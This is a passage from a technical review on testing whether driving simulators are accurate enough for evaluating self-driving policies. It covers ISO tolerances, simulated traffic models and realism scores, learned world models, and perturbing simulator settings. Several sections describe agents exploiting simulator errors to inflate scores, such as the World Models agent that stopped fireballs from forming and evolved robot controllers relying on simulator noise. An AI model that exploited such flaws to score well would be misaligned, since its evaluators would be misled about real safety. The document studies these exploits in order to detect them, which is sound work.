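| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically zero | practically zero |

The researchers chose a 1-centimetre tolerance for town driving, where an error of a metre could turn a near miss into a collision, and they advise others to set their own.

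Collisions also disturbed cars that were not involved in them. When one car hit the pedestrian, the other car's path became unpredictable about five seconds later. A score that includes driving after a collision therefore depends partly on chance.

A few repeats can easily miss rare deviations. In early trials, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. If such deviations occur in 0.3 per cent of runs, the probability of seeing none is 74 per cent with 100 repeats and 5 per cent with 1,000. Chance and colleagues report the worst deviation rather than the average because an average would hide three bad runs in a thousand.

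The cars in these tests followed fixed paths, with no driving policy in control. A policy might correct small deviations or amplify them, so developers need to repeat the test with their own policy driving. The results come from one computer and an old version of CARLA, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

If the same policy sometimes passes a scenario and sometimes fails it, the developer should report how often it passes. But a simulator can give the same result in every run and still be inaccurate. Chance et al. point out that rounding errors, for instance, can be identical each time.

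### Replaying recorded controls

To compare a simulated car with a real one, the developer first records the steering, accelerator and brake commands from a real drive, then feeds them to the simulated car from the same starting position and speed and compares the two paths. *Assessing the Reality Gap*, a guide for robotics researchers, calls the difference between the paths offline replay error. It recommends measuring this error as a check that needs few resources when testing a policy on the real machine is not feasible.

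The driving policy plays no part in this test, so any difference comes from the vehicle model or from the measurements. Small errors accumulate over time. If the simulated brakes are too strong by 0.1 metres per second squared, the car's position is wrong by 1.25 metres after five seconds of braking. A good model may therefore drift by a few metres over a one-minute replay, but an error of half a metre after a one-second swerve may point to a serious fault. It is better to compare short stretches, and to include accelerations and turning rates as well as positions.

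*Physics-Informed Neural State-Space Modeling of Battery-Electric Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) applies this method to a simulator for automated parking. The researchers replayed recorded commands from 16 field tests and compared the simulated forward speed, turning rate and acceleration in two directions with the measurements. They scored each match from zero to one using an ISO method based on timing, size, slope and whether the simulated curve stays within a corridor around the measured one.

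Sensor noise lowers this score even when the model is right, so the researchers also scored the signals after filtering out everything faster than 5 cycles per second from both. The filter is reasonable for parking, but it would hide some errors in a fast manoeuvre. For example, it would remove most of the motion of a wheel bouncing on its tyre, which happens about 10 to 14 times a second. The researchers sensibly kept the unfiltered scores too.

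The main weakness of replay is that most recorded driving is gentle. A fleet may have millions of kilometres of recordings in which the tyres never came close to sliding. A vehicle model with no limit on tyre grip could reproduce nearly all of these recordings.

### ISO's steering tests

ISO has standard methods for comparing a simulated car with a real one in specified manoeuvres. The gentlest is the weave test, for which ISO (2025) has drafted a validation standard. A driver or steering robot takes a car along a straight track at 100 km/h and turns the wheel smoothly from side to side, with one full cycle every five seconds. The simulator receives the recorded steering and speed. Analysts then calculate 21 values from each set of results, such as how quickly the car responds and how much it turns for a given steering angle. The simulator passes if each value satisfies

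|simulated value − measured value|/|simulated value| ≤ 15%

In one of ISO's two examples, the largest error is 9.8 per cent and the simulator passes. In the other, 6 of the 21 values miss the tolerance, the largest error is 27.8 per cent, and the simulator fails. The developer can then improve the model or justify a looser tolerance for the intended use. ISO also allows the parties involved to agree on different tolerances from the start, so a reader can learn little from "validated to the ISO method" without knowing the tolerances.

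A kinematic model would probably fail. The real cars in the two examples turned at 0.30 and 0.27 degrees per second for each degree of steering-wheel angle. A kinematic car at the same speed, with axles 2.7 metres apart and a steering wheel that turns 15 degrees for each degree at the front wheels, would turn at about 0.69. Under ISO's formula, that is an error of 56 per cent relative to the first car.

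But a simulator can pass the weave test and still be useless for emergency braking. Because the recorded speed is an input to the simulation, ISO recommends leaving out the brake model. Sideways acceleration in the test also peaks at about 2 metres per second squared, roughly a quarter of what dry asphalt allows, and the analysis concentrates on values around 1 metre per second squared.

Other ISO methods test the car closer to its limit. For steady cornering, ISO (2016) requires at least three physical tests, typically on a circle with a 100-metre radius or at constant speed with increasing steering. Where possible, the tests continue until the car can no longer hold a steady turn. The method compares simulated and measured sideways acceleration, steering-wheel angle, body roll and the angle between where the car points and where it is going. For sudden steering, ISO (2020) drafted a method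 that compares delays, response times and overshoot, starting at a sideways acceleration of about 4 metres per second squared.

The toughest test is the sine-with-dwell, which regulators use for electronic stability control, the system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. A robot swerves the car one way and then the other, holds the wheel for half a second at the second peak, and straightens up. It repeats this with increasing steering angles. To simulate the test, ISO (2016) requires a tyre model that covers the loss of sideways force in a slide and the combined effect of braking and cornering. According to ISO, a simulator that can't reproduce steady cornering should not be used for this test.

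In all of these tests, an exploitable model would tend to outperform the real car by responding sooner, holding a tighter line at the same speed or starting to slide later. An error in the other direction is still a fault, but it makes the simulated test harsher and does not make a late swerve look safe.

### Braking, and what a tolerance allows

The steering standards leave braking largely untested. ISO's *Passenger cars — Stopping distance at straight-line braking with ABS* (2022) describes how to measure a car's stopping distance on a track with the anti-lock brakes fully engaged. The method is for real cars, but the same stop is easy to simulate. If the simulated car consistently stops in a shorter distance than the real one, its modelled brakes or tyres are too good.

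How closely the simulation must match the real car depends on the driving policy. If a developer applied the weave test's 15 per cent tolerance to grip, real grip could be 15 per cent below the simulated value. A car that brakes from 50 km/h and stops just before touching an obstacle in simulation would then hit it at √0.15 times its original speed, or about 19 km/h. The impact speed is this high because braking removes more speed per metre as the car slows. The tolerance can therefore be far too loose for a policy that leaves little margin, although it may be adequate for one that always stops five metres short.

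ISO's formula also allows a larger error in the dangerous direction. Because it divides by the simulated value, a simulator could overstate real grip by up to 17.6 per cent and still pass, but understate it by only 13 per cent. ISO chose the formula because simulated values contain no measurement noise, and for the weave test the difference hardly matters. For grip, a safer rule would limit overstatement more tightly than understatement.

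### Staying inside the tested range

After these comparisons, a developer knows the range in which the vehicle model is accurate, but a policy can leave that range during a test. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) proposes checking every simulated run for this, either during the run or afterwards from the log. In its example, a bicycle-type model is valid up to a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and a model with separate left and right wheels up to 8. If a test run with the simpler model goes above 3, the result does not count, and the tester has to repeat the run with the better model or on a real vehicle.

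The limits of 3 and 8 are specific to that example, but the rule suits learned driving policies well because nobody has to know what the error is or whether the policy has exploited it. The rule also catches the cases that matter most, since emergency stops and swerves are the most likely to exceed the range of a simple model. But a developer may discard such runs without repeating them, which would remove the hardest tests from the score.

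Friction needs separate treatment because it depends on the road as much as on the car. ISO forbids developers to adjust a model's inputs just to improve the match, but allows them to enter the actual friction of the test track. That is reasonable for checking the model's equations, but a model that passes every test on a dry track with μ = 0.9 can still give the wrong answer for a wet street if someone leaves the setting at 0.9. ISO also warns that the tyres used to build a model may differ in wear and age from those on the test car, and the same is true of a car in service. A claim about braking safety should therefore state the friction values tested and the lowest value at which the policy still stopped in time.

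## Checking simulated road users and learned simulators

A track test can show that a simulated car brakes like the real one, but not how the driver behind would have reacted. In a simulator, that driver's behaviour comes from a recording, a formula or a neural network, and each has its own errors. Learned simulators also generate the camera images, so their errors can change both the images the driving policy receives and the obstacles it encounters.

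### One merge in three kinds of traffic

Suppose the human driver in a recording waited and joined a motorway behind a car travelling at 25 metres per second. A policy instead joins 15 metres ahead of that car, at a steady 20 metres per second. The gap closes at 5 metres per second, so the cars collide after three seconds unless the car behind slows down.

Under log replay, the other car keeps its speed because its recorded driver had nobody to brake for, and the policy fails. A real driver could easily have prevented the collision. After a one-second reaction time, 10 metres would remain, and braking at 1.25 metres per second squared would be enough. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) warns that replay makes drivers seem much more aggressive than they really are. Replay equally penalises a cautious policy that brakes earlier than the human driver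 it replaces and gets hit from behind.

Log replay can also make a policy look too safe. If the car behind braked in the recording to let the human driver in, it will brake at the same moment in the replay, however aggressively the policy merges. A scoring rule that excuses every rear-end collision might also fail to penalize a forced merge.

Rule-based traffic reacts, usually according to a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model. It sets a car's acceleration to

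*a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*d*/*s*)²], where *d* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v*/(2√(*ab*))

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the speed its driver would like, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δ*v* the closing speed. The desired gap *d* depends on a minimum gap *s*₀, a time headway *T*, and the driver's ordinary acceleration *a* and braking *b*. With plausible settings (*v*₀ = 30, *s*₀ = 2, *T* = 1.5, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2), the following driver wants a gap of 84 metres but has only 15. The formula therefore gives braking of about 31 metres per second squared, four times what dry asphalt allows. Unless the programmer has capped the braking, the policy cuts in without a collision. Montali and colleagues call such traffic "overly accommodating", and a policy trained in it can learn to treat any gap as large enough.

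Learned traffic comes from a network trained on recorded driving. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses all three kinds of traffic in nuPlan. Its learned version builds on SMART, a network that picks each road user's next movement much as a language model picks the next word. Ideally, such a network reproduces the whole spread of human reactions. In this merge, a driver who takes longer than about 2.7 seconds to react will hit the tested car even when braking fully. If one driver in a thousand is that slow, the correct crash probability is 0.1 per cent.

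| Traffic | What the following car does | Simulated chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Keeps its recorded speed | 100% |
| Rule-based, without a braking cap | Brakes at once, as hard as necessary | 0% |
| Learned | Reacts like the drivers in its training data | 0.1%, if slow reactions are as common in simulation as in reality |

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) points out that rule-based drivers follow the vehicle in front and cannot react to one in the next lane, so they ignore a merging car until it has moved over. "Reactive" traffic may also include road users who don't react at all. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's developers left pedestrians and cyclists out of the reactive mode because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

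### The choice of traffic can reverse a ranking

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ran the same planners in nuPlan twice, once with rule-based traffic and once with a learned model controlling the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car. The table shows some of their scores out of 100 on a set of difficult scenes.

| Planner | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
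| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human path | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PDM-Closed beat both learned planners in rule-based traffic but lost to both in learned traffic. It bases its plans on the Intelligent Driver Model, so it may benefit from traffic that follows the same model. Four of the five learned planners in the study did better in learned traffic.

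The human's path is a useful control because the human completed these drives on a real road. Its score of 68.8 suggests that rule-based cars create conflicts that didn't occur in the real drives. Peng and colleagues show one at a junction where a rule-based car takes its right of way and a learned one yields. However, the recorded path can't respond to other road users, so it does best in traffic that stays closest to the recording. Learned planners may get a similar advantage, since they imitate the same kind of data as the traffic model. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the traffic, but it has no real-world results to show which ranking is right.

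Planners also do better in the kind of traffic they trained with. *CaRL* (2025) reports that imitation planners score between 85 and 90 in replayed traffic, which resembles their training data, but have trouble adapting to rule-based traffic. The paper's own planner, trained by reinforcement learning on 500 million nuPlan samples, scores 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in rule-based traffic, but both scores come from the simulator it trained in.

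### How Waymo's challenge scores realism

The best-known test of simulated road users is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023. An entrant's model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and produces 32 simulations of the next eight seconds, each with up to 128 road users. The organisers then estimate from those simulations how probable the real outcome was.

They do this one measurement at a time. For speed, they build a histogram of a simulated car's speeds and look up the bar that contains the recorded speed. If a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in that bar, the likelihood is 0.25. They average the logarithms of these likelihoods over the drive and convert the average back into a number between 0 and 1. The original score combined nine measurements:

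- speed, acceleration, turning rate and the change in turning rate
- distance to the nearest object, time to collision and whether a collision occurred
- distance to the road edge and whether the road user left the road

The final score is a weighted average in which collisions and road departures count double. Montali and colleagues chose likelihoods because unrealistic traffic can easily score well on simpler measures, for example when cars avoid collisions by never moving.

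In 2023, random movement scored 0.155, cars that kept a constant speed and direction scored 0.287, and the winner scored 0.645. An exact copy of the real future scored only 0.722, because the histograms pool all moments of a drive and so spread the probability over several bars. A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean 70 per cent of the behaviour is realistic.

The scoring has since changed, so results from different years are not directly comparable. *RLFTSim* (2026) reports that the 2025 version adds traffic-light violations. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that a model called SMART-R1 scored 0.7855 on that version, with 0.919 for map-based measurements but only 0.494 for speeds, accelerations and turning. Waymo did not hold a formal challenge in 2026 but has kept the leaderboard open.

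Much of the realism score probably reflects ordinary driving. SUMO, a traffic simulator that uses hand-written rules, reached 0.653 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). A higher score also doesn't guarantee more competent drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a version of SMART with simulated drivers that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART scored higher on realism, 0.755 against 0.725, although it collided more and completed fewer drives. SMART may deserve the higher score if real drivers behave that way, but the score is not a suitable measure of safe driving.

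Waymo's recordings contain few collisions, and some entrants in the 2023 challenge discarded simulated futures that ended in one. Montali and colleagues object that distracted drivers exist, and that this filtering can also remove collisions caused by the tested car, which makes its driving look safer than it is. The challenge also assumed that no road user appears or disappears during the eight-second simulation. A child therefore never steps out from behind a parked van, so a policy is not penalised for driving past the van too fast.

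The realism score has also become a training target. *RLFTSim* describes traffic models trained by reinforcement learning with this score as their reward. This may well produce better traffic, but it also inflates the score, so these models need testing with a different measure.

### Reactions to manoeuvres that nobody recorded

The most important gap for safety testing is that entrants' models control the tested car as well as the traffic around it. A model that moves every car can coordinate their movements so that they don't collide. In a real test, the policy being tested controls its own car and may do something that the traffic model did not predict.

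In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated new paths for the tested car in nuPlan scenes, such as a different turn, a lane change or an unexpected stop. They kept a path if it was physically possible, differed clearly from the recording and forced other drivers to react. They also checked by hand that a reasonable driver could avoid a collision. These checks left 2,636 scenarios. When the other road users simply repeated their recorded movements, at least one of them hit the tested car in 83 per cent of the scenarios.

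The researchers then retrained several traffic models on nuPlan data and counted the collisions with the tested car that were the simulated drivers' fault.

| Traffic model | Collisions per scenario, model also controls the tested car | Collisions per scenario, tested car takes a new path |
|---|---|---|
| SMART (won the 2024 challenge) | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| TrajTok (won the 2025 challenge) | 0.010 | 0.141 |
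| MTR | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| VBD | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| Log replay | not applicable | 0.983 |

All the learned models do much better than log replay, but SMART's collisions rise elevenfold and TrajTok's fourteenfold when the models no longer control the tested car. MTR matches recorded paths much less closely than VBD, yet its simulated drivers cause fewer collisions here. A model's realism on recorded manoeuvres is therefore a poor predictor of how it reacts to new ones.

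Earlier studies found that traffic models scored higher on realism when they updated their plans less often, since each update is a chance for errors to build up. Zhang and colleagues generally found that simulated drivers reacted better with more frequent updates, because a driver cannot respond to a lane change until its next update. A traffic model tuned for the leaderboard may therefore react too slowly in a safety test.

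The tested car in these scenarios follows a fixed path and never swerves or brakes to avoid a collision, so a competent policy would probably have fewer collisions. A low collision count doesn't prove that the simulated traffic is realistic either, since drivers who braked impossibly hard for everyone would score perfectly. Zhang and colleagues therefore also check accelerations. SMART had an infeasible-acceleration rate of 9.7 per cent, against 0.2 per cent for log replay, so its simulated drivers may have avoided some collisions by braking harder than any real car could.

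### An agent that trained in a learned game

Agents can exploit learned simulators in even stranger ways. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the player scores by surviving. They then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, and it could even make fireballs disappear as they started to form.

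Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by making the network's predictions more random. A setting called temperature controls how often the network picks a less likely next event. The table gives the agent's average survival time, in game steps, at several temperatures.

| Temperature during training | Learned game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
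| 1.3 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived almost to the game's time limit in the imitation, but in the real game it did slightly worse than the average of 210 for an agent that moved at random. More randomness made the exploit unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the imitation so hard that the agent learned less.

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent also received the network's internal state, which made the game easier to manipulate. A driving policy in a learned simulator normally sees only the generated images, so it would have to find an exploit through its driving alone. But the exploit would look similar. Other cars would stop being dangerous when the policy moved in a certain way.

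### Crashes that turn into near misses

A model trained to continue driving videos learns what usually happens next. When two cars head for each other in a recording, one nearly always brakes or steers away in time. If a policy drives straight at a parked lorry, the model may follow this pattern and generate a video in which the car passes the lorry without hitting it.

Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *ReSim*, describe earlier driving simulators as safe but inaccurate for this reason. They show that one of these, Vista, fails to follow a command to steer off the road. If the policy in a safety test had given that command, the simulation would not have shown the mistake.

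ReSim's training data includes bad driving. It combines four million clips of driving videos from the web, 85,000 samples of carefully labelled human driving, and 88,000 clips from CARLA, about half of them hazardous. In the hazardous clips, a competent program drove for one second, then a reckless one took over for four. The reckless program turned off course, forced lane changes, or disabled the brakes and accelerated into the vehicle ahead.

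The extra data helped even with ordinary manoeuvres. The developers estimated the car's path from each generated video and compared it with the commanded path, using 540 samples from a dataset that ReSim had not trained on. The average difference was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them. Real videos of the same drives gave 0.58, which is roughly the measurement error. But for hazardous manoeuvres, the developers relied on which videos people preferred, so they did not measure how often ReSim shows a crash when one would really occur.

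They also used ReSim to choose between two policies in 300 scenes where one failed and the other succeeded. Each policy alone scored about 47 out of 100, and always picking the right one would have scored 94.2. Choosing with ReSim raised the score to 74.1, a little over half of the possible improvement, or to 69.7 without the CARLA clips. Simply averaging the two policies' paths scored 66.8. The failures were identified by NAVSIM's simulated scoring, not by real crashes.

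CARLA is a reasonable source of examples of dangerous driving because nobody gets hurt, but ReSim can also learn CARLA's errors. If cars in CARLA stop too quickly on wet roads, cars in ReSim's generated videos may do the same.

### What developers publish about current simulators

Much of what companies have shown of their learned simulators is example videos, including in Waymo's announcement of the Waymo World Model and Tesla's presentation of its simulator at a conference in October 2025. Videos can show a simulator producing a convincing flood or cut-in, but not how often it gets one wrong. The British company Wayve published more about its simulator GAIA-2 in 2025, including scores for image quality and for whether vehicles appear where the user placed them. Those scores don't cover how the vehicles react to the tested car.

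Researchers outside NVIDIA have tested Cosmos 3, the company's general-purpose world model. In *ReactDrive*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely six simulators followed commands to change lanes, accelerate, brake and stop in 100 scenes from each of two datasets. On Waymo's data, GEM, an older simulator, had more than four times the path error of Cosmos 3. The researchers' own simulator, also called ReactDrive, had an error about a fifth lower than Cosmos 3's. Lane changes were much harder than stops, with about four times the error for Cosmos 3.

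No recording shows how other drivers would have reacted to these invented manoeuvres, so Wang and colleagues asked people to compare the videos. The judges preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 96 per cent of 623 comparisons with the other five simulators. This is good evidence that its traffic looks more plausible, but people may not notice a driver who brakes half a second too early.

The study also treats fewer collisions as better. On Waymo's data, a detector flagged possible collisions in 0.26 per cent of ReactDrive's frames and 0.47 per cent of Cosmos 3's. But a simulator used for safety tests should produce as many collisions as the manoeuvres would really cause, and this measure would give the best score to one that turned every crash into a near miss.

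Measuring image quality cannot replace these tests. When the researchers removed the part of ReactDrive that predicts other road users' movements, a standard image-quality score improved slightly, but the simulator followed commands less accurately and its traffic strayed further from the recordings.

### Four checks on a simulator and its best results

The simplest check of a learned simulator is to command a deviation, such as a swerve onto the verge, and see whether the simulated car follows it. A separate program has to estimate the car's path from the generated video, as comma.ai's developers do with their simulator. Running the same program on real video shows how much of the difference between the commanded and estimated paths is measurement error. The commands should include manoeuvres that no sensible driver would make, because a policy under test may make them.

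Developers can also start the simulator just before a recorded crash, give it the real car's movements and see whether it reproduces the crash. The walking robot's auditors ran a similar test with falls, which their simulators mostly failed to predict. The crashes must not come from the training data, and there should be many of them, because a simulator that reproduces all of 60 known crashes could still miss up to about 5 per cent of such crashes.

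The test also needs recordings without crashes. Suppose a manoeuvre causes a crash once in 1,000 attempts. A simulator that shows 80 per cent of real crashes, but also shows a crash in 1 per cent of harmless attempts, would give a crash rate nearly eleven times the real one. Training a policy in such a simulator could push the reported rate too low.

Objects that vanish need a separate check, because a missing car cannot cause a collision. A tracking program can list every vehicle and pedestrian that disappears without leaving the picture or passing behind something. It should also list sudden arrivals, such as a truck that Cosmos 3 placed directly in front of the car during a right turn in Wang and colleagues' test. In OmniDreams, developers can compare the stored positions of road users with what a detector finds in the generated images. If a car is missing only from the images, the policy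 may hit it without having been able to see it, which would make the score too low.

Finally, someone should watch the tested policy's best runs as well as its failures, and look for traffic that yields without reason. A polite driver looks normal on video, so developers can also check the logs for how hard the following car braked and how soon it reacted in every merge, and compare both with recordings of human drivers in similar gaps. They can also run an older policy, developed elsewhere, through the same scenes. If the new policy scores better but other cars brake much harder for it, its higher score may come from their yielding.

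## Changing the simulator to expose an exploit

A developer can test for exploits by changing the simulator slightly, running the same policy again and seeing whether its score holds up. This works even when nobody suspects a particular part of the simulator, whereas checking a tyre model against a test track, or simulated drivers against recordings, requires the developer to choose which part to examine. A policy that drives well should still score well after any change that could also happen on a real road, such as a slipperier surface or brakes that respond a little later. An exploit relies on a particular error, so it should stop working when that error changes. For instance, the seekers that surfed on boxes could not have done so in a simulator that made agents push against the ground to move.

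The idea comes from evolutionary robotics, where researchers in the 1990s were trying to use simulators to evolve controllers that would also work on real robots.

### Too little noise and too much

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much random noise a simulator should contain. They based their simulator on measurements of a real Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They evolved small neural networks for two tasks: avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. For each task, they did five runs without noise, five with as much noise as they had measured on the robot, and five with twice as much. They then put the 30 networks on the real robot and scored each out of ten for how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

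| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, finding the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers gave these marks themselves, and each average covers only five controllers, so small differences between averages mean little. Two of the failures are more informative.

One controller, evolved without noise, scored well by circling the room and turning exactly 90 degrees each time. It was blind on one side, which did no harm as long as every turn was perfect. The real robot never turned through quite the same angle twice, so it hit things.

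The other controller evolved with double noise and found the lamp almost perfectly in simulation. Each of its two light sensors drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received slightly too little light to drive the wheels. In the simulator, noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold at once, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

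That robot failed when conditions became easier, so its failure can't be explained by reality being harder than the simulator. Similarly, if a driving policy's score falls when the tyres grip better or the brakes respond sooner, the policy has probably adapted to the simulator's particular settings.

### Minimal simulations

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) explains that extra noise had not helped because it was present in every trial, so controllers could rely on it like any other feature of the simulator. Jakobi therefore recommended changing the simulator between trials, as well as including realistic noise within each one.

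Jakobi's method starts with a list of the real effects the behaviour depends on, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The simulator models these effects roughly and varies them a little from trial to trial, so that a controller has to tolerate errors in them. A simulator also contains features that don't exist in reality and are there only because the program needs some value. The method varies these so much that no controller can score reliably by using them. Jakobi called the result a minimal simulation, because it can leave out or distort almost everything that is not on the list.

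Jakobi tried this on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. A light shone on the robot from one side of the first corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards that side. The simulator had no junction. When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it into the middle of a second one, with an unbroken wall behind it in place of the corridor it had just left. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that part of the wall high in some trials, low in others and random in others. He also varied the corridor width between 13 and 23 centimetres, the robot's starting angle, the lengths of the corridor and its lit section, the range of the infrared sensors and a steady pull to one side.

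The simulator took about 300 lines of code and, in four hours, ran the equivalent of 17 months of trials on a real robot. Jakobi then tested one evolved controller 60 times in real mazes, and it turned the right way every time. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator, so the controller also worked outside the simulated range of widths.

This approach, now called domain randomisation, varies the simulator's parameters so that a policy cannot depend on one setting. Developers mostly use it for training, but the same variations can test a finished policy. The weakness in both uses is that somebody has to think of what to vary. Jakobi warned that the artificial features of a simulator can be hard to spot. If nobody varies one of them, a policy can exploit it in every trial.

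### Robot swarms that did little better than a random walk

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux used real trials to find out for which controllers they could trust the simulator. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) describes their method, the transferability approach. At intervals during evolution, the researchers run some controllers on the robot and compare their real scores with their simulated ones. They use the differences to build a model that predicts the difference for controllers that have not run on the robot. Evolution then keeps to controllers that the simulator probably scores correctly. A few real trials can therefore guide a long search, but the prediction is least certain for behaviour unlike anything the robot has tried, which would probably include a new exploit.

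Hasselmann and colleagues' own experiment shows what can happen without real trials. They used nine evolutionary methods to design neural networks for a swarm of 20 small robots. The swarm had five missions, such as gathering on a black patch or carrying imaginary food to a nest. Each design run could use up to 200,000 simulations. All the methods added noise to the simulator and varied the robots' starting positions, which is standard practice.

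In simulation, all nine methods clearly beat a control program that made the robots wander at random. On real robots, they were only slightly better than the control, and the differences between them disappeared. A method called Chocolate, which can only combine ready-made behaviours such as "stop" and "move towards the light", lost much less of its score when moved to real robots.

The real robots tended to get stuck against the walls and each other, while the simulated ones slid past. Hasselmann and colleagues think the simulator modelled friction too crudely. Sensor noise doesn't correct that, so robustness to one kind of variation is weak evidence of robustness to another.

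The random walkers scored about the same in simulation and reality. The researchers take this as a sign that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the evolved networks had overfitted to it. But this evidence alone is not enough to call the simulator accurate, because a random walker turns away whenever it meets an obstacle and so hardly depends on friction.

### Whether a different simulator would have given warning

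A cheaper alternative to testing on real robots is to test in a simulator that played no part in the design. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, checked how well this works with 1,021 controllers from earlier swarm experiments, all designed in the same simulator and tested on real robots. They compared that simulator's predictions with those from a version with different settings. They report squared errors, so the table gives their square roots as a percentage of the real score.

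| Type of controller | Median error, simulator used for design | Median error, different simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All controllers | 100% | 51% |
| Evolved neural networks | about 510% | 100% |
| Assembled from ready-made parts | 32% | 30% |
| Designed by people | 28% | 24% |

Changing the simulator made a large difference only for the evolved networks, which had the most freedom to adapt to the original simulator. Even for these networks, the error in the new prediction was typically as large as the real score.

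The second simulator was also little help in choosing between controllers. Across 43,520 pairs, the controller that scored higher in it did better in reality 54 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for the original simulator and 50 per cent for a coin toss. A second simulator can therefore reveal an inflated score without showing which policy is better. Ligot and Birattari had chosen the second simulator's settings in earlier work to reproduce known drops in performance. Settings drawn at random from a range did somewhat worse, with a median error of 64 per cent.

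The second simulator can be made just by changing the noise settings of the first. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* describes this method and treats the size of the drop in performance between the two simulators as a sign of how well a controller will transfer to real robots.

### A procedure for a driving policy

For a self-driving car, the test could go as follows:

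1. Freeze the policy and run it several times through a fixed set of scenes with the original settings.
2. Change one setting at a time: tyre friction, the delay before the brakes and steering respond, the physics time step, and the lighting or rendering method. Draw new values for each drive and keep them fixed until it ends.
3. Change several settings together, because a policy may cope with less grip or slower brakes but not with both.
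4. Run the policy in a simulator that nobody has used to train it, tune it or choose between versions.
5. Put a reference policy, developed elsewhere, through the same changes.
6. Find the scenes where the tested policy's results fall much further than the reference policy's, and compare the logs from before and after the change.

Repeated runs matter because the same settings can produce different results. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel as possible causes. Estimates of how often this happens differ widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports inconsistent results in 1 to 5 per cent of tests, depending on what counted as a failure. Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios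 in CARLA were potentially inconsistent, according to a summary of their work in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

Suppose that a policy passes each of 400 scenes 90 per cent of the time. If a developer runs each scene once before a change to the simulator and once after, about 36 scenes will go from pass to fail even if the change has no effect. About 36 others will go from fail to pass. The developer should therefore look at the net change in the number of passes, and rerun any scene before attributing its result to an exploit.

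The reference policy shows how much harder the change made the test. If the tested policy falls from 95 to 80 per cent and the reference policy from 90 to 86, the tested policy has lost 11 points more than the added difficulty seems to explain. Hasselmann and colleagues' random walk served a similar purpose, but a reference policy for driving should be competent enough to brake and swerve in the same scenes.

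For camera images, the developer can change the renderer, as comma.ai did when it tested policies with different programs for estimating distance. NVIDIA's MAPA test similarly changes which side of the lane the human drove on.

The policy from the earlier example brakes so late from 50 km/h that it stops one metre short of an obstacle when μ is 0.9. It hits the obstacle once μ falls below about 0.83. A policy that stops five metres short at the original setting avoids the obstacle until μ falls to about 0.62. If the logs show the car braking at the same point in the original and lower-friction runs, with only the tyre force different, then the policy depended on the extra grip.

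### How far to vary each setting

Jakobi advised basing the range on how inaccurate the simulator is likely to be. In driving, the range also has to cover real differences between roads, tyres and cars. For brake delay, a developer could measure several cars from the fleet, take the shortest and longest delays, and widen the range to allow for measurement error.

Testing too narrow a range of friction values can miss an exploit. Suppose a simulator uses μ = 0.9 but the real road has μ = 0.75. A developer who varies friction by 5 per cent either way tests values between about 0.86 and 0.95. The late-braking policy passes at all of these values but would crash on the real road.

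A range that is too wide produces failures that no policy could avoid. In the earlier braking example, no policy could stop for the obstacle 15 metres ahead when μ is below about 0.66. Such cases should count in an estimate of crash risk if they occur on real roads, but failing them does not show that the policy exploited the simulator. According to Jakobi, too much variation during training can prevent any reliable controller from evolving.

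The time step needs different treatment from other simulator settings because it has no real-world value to match. Developers should only shorten it, since a longer step makes the physics less accurate and a lower score would then be weak evidence of an exploit.

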